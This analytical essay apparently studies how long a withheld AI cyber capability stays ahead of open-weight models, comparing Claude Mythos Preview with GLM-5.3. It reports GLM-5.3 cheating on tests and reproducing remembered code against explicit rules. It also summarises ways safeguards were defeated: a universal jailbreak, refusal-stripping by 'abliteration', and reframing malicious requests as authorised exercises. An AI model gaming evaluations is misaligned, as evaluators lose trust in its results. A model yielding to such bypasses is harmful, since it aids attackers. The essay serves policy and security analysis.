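In October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Under the draft, exporting a model's weights would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions, which the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

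- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top 10 in certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). The ranking condition could catch many smaller models, because the draft doesn't specify who does the ranking and a top-10 place on one narrow measure might be enough to qualify.

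The licence may not delay anything, however. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic authorisation for open-source releases. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes this authorisation as "immediate approval upon filing". If it works that way, Moonshot would fill in a form and publish as before. The main open question, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, is whether the licence will be extra paperwork or a real control. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final, which would shorten the lag at first.

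The draft is much stricter about cyberattacks. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic authorisation applies only to technologies that need a licence, not to banned ones. If officials treat publishing weights as an export, a final rule could make every Chinese developer withhold this capability at once. None of the four bans on AI technology that Akin lists concerns biology, so the draft would do little to delay access to AI help with making pathogens.

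The US government has no comparable proposal. In August it told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to Business Standard. It had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, and Zhou describes its strategy as a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Attackers can still download a model that a procurement ban bars US agencies from using. The leading American companies withhold their weights by choice and could decide to release them.

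The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks but may still publish the weights. Many open-weight models fall below this threshold, including Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b by Epoch AI's estimates.

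### "Someone else will release it"

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can argue that its decision hardly matters, because someone else would soon publish an equally capable model. This argument depends on five premises.

1. Another developer will reach c.
2. That developer will publish the weights with c intact.
3. It will do so soon.
4. Publishing now will not change what it does.
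5. The months in between are worth little.

Past cases support the first premise, since followers eventually matched GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. The second was safer to assume in the spring of 2026 than in November, by which time Chinese companies had begun to remove offensive cyber skills before release. The third depends on which developer is making the argument. It was roughly true for Moonshot with K2.6, because the wait would have been eight weeks at most, but false for Google with Gemini 3 Pro, because the wait was seven months.

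The fourth premise is weakest when several developers use the same argument. If Moonshot and Z.ai each publish because they expect the other to, both predictions come true only because both companies acted on them. An agreement or a law could make both predictions false.

Whether the last premise holds depends on the defence. The DNA-screening programme, for example, might be five months or four years from completion. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated (The Next Web).

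The argument applies a version of what researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people already face from closed models and older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and presents evidence of the added risk. The assessor then judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

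Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too weak to measure the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that people who disagreed had often examined different steps. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, similarly found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks. The best open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, so neither assessment provides much evidence about a model that can attack a company network by itself.

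Kapoor's marginal risk framework compares a release with what attackers can already use. The argument that "someone else will release it" instead compares it with what a developer expects attackers to have later, and that expectation may be wrong. If no rival publishes, a company that withheld its model can still release it, but a company that already published cannot take the weights back.

Comparing each release only with what is already downloadable misses how small additions accumulate. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the open-weight record on the ECI rose from 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 148.2 (Kimi K2.5), 149.9 (GLM-5.1) and 151.6 (Kimi K2.6). Each release added less than two points, so each developer could call its contribution minor. Together the three added five points, which is more than four months of progress at the frontier. Fixing the capability c in advance avoids this problem,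 because one of those releases has to be the first to include it.

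## A full estimate for one case: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

The best case for applying all these corrections together is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on sale. The model was unusually good at turning software flaws into attacks. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that the company held it back because nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits for the model.

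Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private, as it does with its other leading models, and also restricted access to the model, which was unusual. Each decision has its own delay.

### Sixteen days until a near match went on sale

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's expert-level short tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts. If the relevant capability is solving tasks like these, restricting Mythos Preview delayed public use by 16 days.

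The two models looked closer than they were because some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend refers to the stronger version. GPT-5.5 was only three months ahead (90% confidence interval: 1 to 5 months). The difference is clearest in writing exploits.

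The restriction lasted longer for exploits, though its end is harder to date. In early June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and offered Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. So about two months into the restriction, the public could buy a model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview, but with safeguards against offensive requests.

Such safeguards delay some attackers more than others. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. An attacker as skilled as those experts might have waited 16 days for GPT-5.5, while a less skilled one had to wait for open weights.

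GPT-5.5 also weakened the protection against distillation. From 23 April, followers could learn from an equally good model for most cyber tasks, though perhaps not for the exploit writing that OpenAI's safeguards were meant to block.

### Why Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, trained it to reject malicious tasks, and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before.

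Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That was 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The licence lets people run, alter and sell the model. It requires a security review only if an organisation with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue wants to offer the model as a service.

The two weeks of hardening did not protect the model for long. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers published modified versions within days of the launch. Anthropic made its own version by "abliteration", which weakens a model's tendency to refuse. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while general scientific ability stayed much the same. Even the unaltered model, which refused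 a plainly malicious request, complied 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, before the full model's. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into an exploit. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Postponing the release of the full model's weights therefore did little or nothing to delay access to anything Flash can do.

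How Z.ai built the model matters more for future estimates than the postponement does. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the base model's general training on text. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

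According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the extra training worked roughly as follows:

1. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them.
2. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable.
3. The grader scored the model's attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if it passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.
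4. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever had earned a good score, using one attempt at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch.

Z.ai deliberately included tasks in finding flaws, Axios reports, so the company is only partly right to call the resulting cyber skill "emergent". It also says the skill grew faster than expected, apparently referring to how much the model improved at exploiting flaws. The statement about post-training doesn't rule out distillation, because training on another model's answers is a kind of post-training. It does mean that Z.ai needed no new base model, so the case is more like DeepSeek-R1, which lagged by 4.3 months, than the long wait for an open-weight GPT-4.

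### Was GLM-5.3 a match?

The 143 days are the right figure only for things that GLM-5.3 can do as well as Mythos Preview. The published tests point in different directions:

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, full exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | its own test of taking control of programs | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
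| CAISI | combined cyber benchmarks | about 4 months behind | US frontier, including restricted models |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months behind | closed frontier |
| Irregular | multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | Mythos Preview: 29.2% of runs |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 of 869 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 |

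Anthropic's result on ExploitBench is the strongest evidence for a match. The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, and the standard error of the difference is:

**√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023**

The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% interval runs from Mythos Preview being three points worse to six points better.

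But 410 attempts on 41 flaws presumably means ten attempts per flaw, so a model could get 50 successes by exploiting five flaws every time or 40 of them once or twice. In an earlier post that counted flaws instead of attempts, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41. The only other model on the scoreboard to do so succeeded on two, with the help of special software. The 56 successful attempts don't show whether GLM-5.3 can exploit nearly as many different flaws as Mythos Preview.

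noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that, depending on the model, only 36% to 83% of the successes on this kind of test used the flaw that the task intended. An attacker would be just as satisfied with another route, but the difference makes close comparisons between models less reliable.

A narrower capability, writing a full exploit for a modern browser engine at least occasionally, is easier to date. In July, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, but GLM-5.3 wrote full exploits 50 times in Anthropic's tests. The capability therefore became downloadable with GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview.

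On long attacks, GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos Preview, and probably well behind, unless Irregular made its scenarios harder between the two tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, so its average could not exceed 23% even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% on the same benchmark. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 more than eight months behind them at the lower end of the skill. GPT-6 Astra has since completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, in separate tests that Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* describes as not identical.

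The two composite estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from 28 August, gives late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just appeared. This implies that GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months gives late January to late February, when the best models were of the Claude Opus 4.6 generation. This implies that GLM-5.3 fell short, unless Epoch AI counted back from its publication in October, which would extend the range just far enough to include Mythos Preview.

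Irregular's tests also suggest that scores for finding flaws may partly reflect memory. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without much skill at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 also reproduced remembered code in other tests that explicitly forbade this. Closed models rely on memory too, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

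Anthropic avoided this problem by having researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown software flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The work took a day of the model's time and less than an hour of human attention. This is one impressive success that Anthropic chose to report, and it doesn't give a success rate.

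None of the testers is entirely disinterested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing of capable open-weight models, so an alarming result helps its case. The software developer jyn notes Anthropic's financial motive for warning people off open models but believes the warning. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to announce that a free model nearly equals the one it restricts. CAISI is part of the US government. Irregular sells security testing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish its results for their own models. Epoch AI does not sell a competing model, but its index takes many scores from developers' own reports.

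Z.ai's self-reported results put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 in writing exploits, and Epoch AI calls Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model card lists the rival scores under Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. If safeguards interfered with the rival model's answers, the true gap is wider.

The tests suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting a given browser flaw but was clearly weaker at long attacks.

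### The estimate in April and the outcome

Suppose someone had estimated the delay on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The usual lag in cyber capabilities was about six months, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stayed on their own trend, they would need:

**6 + 7 = 13 months**

That points to May 2027. Using Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months ahead would widen the range to 9 to 19 months. A 10% yearly chance of a leak would shorten the average by about three weeks. The estimate needed no adjustment for distillation once GPT-5.5 was on sale, and the other leading American companies were unlikely to publish models this strong.

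The actual dates were these:

| Capability | First wider availability | Delay after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level short cyber tasks, as a paid service | 23 April (GPT-5.5) | 16 days |
| Stronger exploit writing, as a paid service with safeguards | early June (Fable 5) | about 2 months |
| Occasional full browser exploits, downloadable | 28 August (GLM-5.3) | 4.7 months |
| Mythos Preview's overall cyber level, downloadable | probably not by mid-October | probably over 6 months |

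For browser exploits, 13 months would have been much too long, and the ordinary six-month lag would have been fairly close. The mistake was to assume that only closed models can jump ahead of their trend. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without a new base model. When a capability seems to come mainly from post-training, it is safer to use the ordinary lag as the central estimate and treat the closed model's months ahead of trend as a reason to raise the upper end of the range.

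Anthropic was only partly responsible for the 4.7 months, which also depended on OpenAI keeping GPT-5.5's weights private. Anthropic would have withheld Mythos Preview's weights even if the model had been harmless. Its response to the danger was to restrict access to the model, which gained 16 days for many tasks.

### What defenders did with the time

Some Glasswing partners used the head start to find and fix many bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI warns that earlier models might have found many of these too, if anyone had spent as much on looking.

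Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the flaws it found to their maintainers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Fixes took about two weeks on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so it is too low for the same reason that averages of finished lags are.

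Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings. Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 claimed findings and 202 fixes on 8 September, 11 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By 2 November the totals had risen to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) from VulnCheck, Garrity's employer.

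The usual way of quoting these numbers, as 0.6% fixed, is too harsh, because most of the findings have never reached a maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a breakdown. Maintainers had received 4,866 findings that were still open, besides the 217 they had fixed, which makes the share fixed:

**217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%**

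This is still very low. The ledger also leaves out much of what partners did with their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, which is more than the ledger's total. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has been sceptical of Glasswing's claims. But even allowing for late entries, 15 new fixes in eight weeks suggests maintainers are not keeping up.

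People have to check each report, which takes longer than generating it. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and called its human capacity the bottleneck. It then began letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real ones of low severity. Another few months of restricted access would have produced many more findings without necessarily getting many more flaws repaired.

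Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users exposed until they install the update. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. By October, this ability was no longer limited to restricted models. In Epoch AI's study, GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits that covered six releases and needed only one click from the victim.

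A software company that spent the summer only on finding flaws may therefore have gained less than one that learned to ship updates faster. Faster updates also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, and the benefit lasts after a model with this capability can be downloaded.

There is little evidence of actual harm. The published accounts of attacks by GLM-5.3 come from testers working in simulated or isolated systems. Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but that was two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were released. VulnCheck attributes 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and has identified two of them that attackers exploited. This is only weakly reassuring, because victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. There is also clear interest in the GLM models. Hackers on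 Russian-language forums were already discussing how to jailbreak GLM-5.2 in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and GLM-5.3's download page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

### What carries over to biology

Parts of this case would probably recur with a model that was dangerous in biology. A rival could start selling a similar model within weeks, and restricting access to the first model would then have little effect unless the rival's safeguards held. Users could strip the refusals from an open-weight model within days of its release. A follower that already had a good enough base model would not have to train a new one.

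The 4.7-month lag is less likely to carry over to biology. Z.ai could let its model practise on many automatically graded tasks, which laboratory work rarely allows. Z.ai also says that its model's cyber skill grew as it scaled up training for other work, mainly programming, and there is less reason to expect practical virology to improve as a by-product. Both differences suggest a longer lag in biology, at least for skills that depend on feedback from real experiments. For biological knowledge that a model can learn from text, the lag might be as short as it was for exploit writing.

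Each month gained would also be worth less. Where Glasswing worked, it was because the same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the owner, who can often repair it in days. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not give defenders a vaccine or a stockpile of masks. Companies that screen DNA orders could use early access to test whether their checks catch what the model suggests, which might take weeks. Most other biological defences take years, and exclusive access to the model would shorten that only a little.
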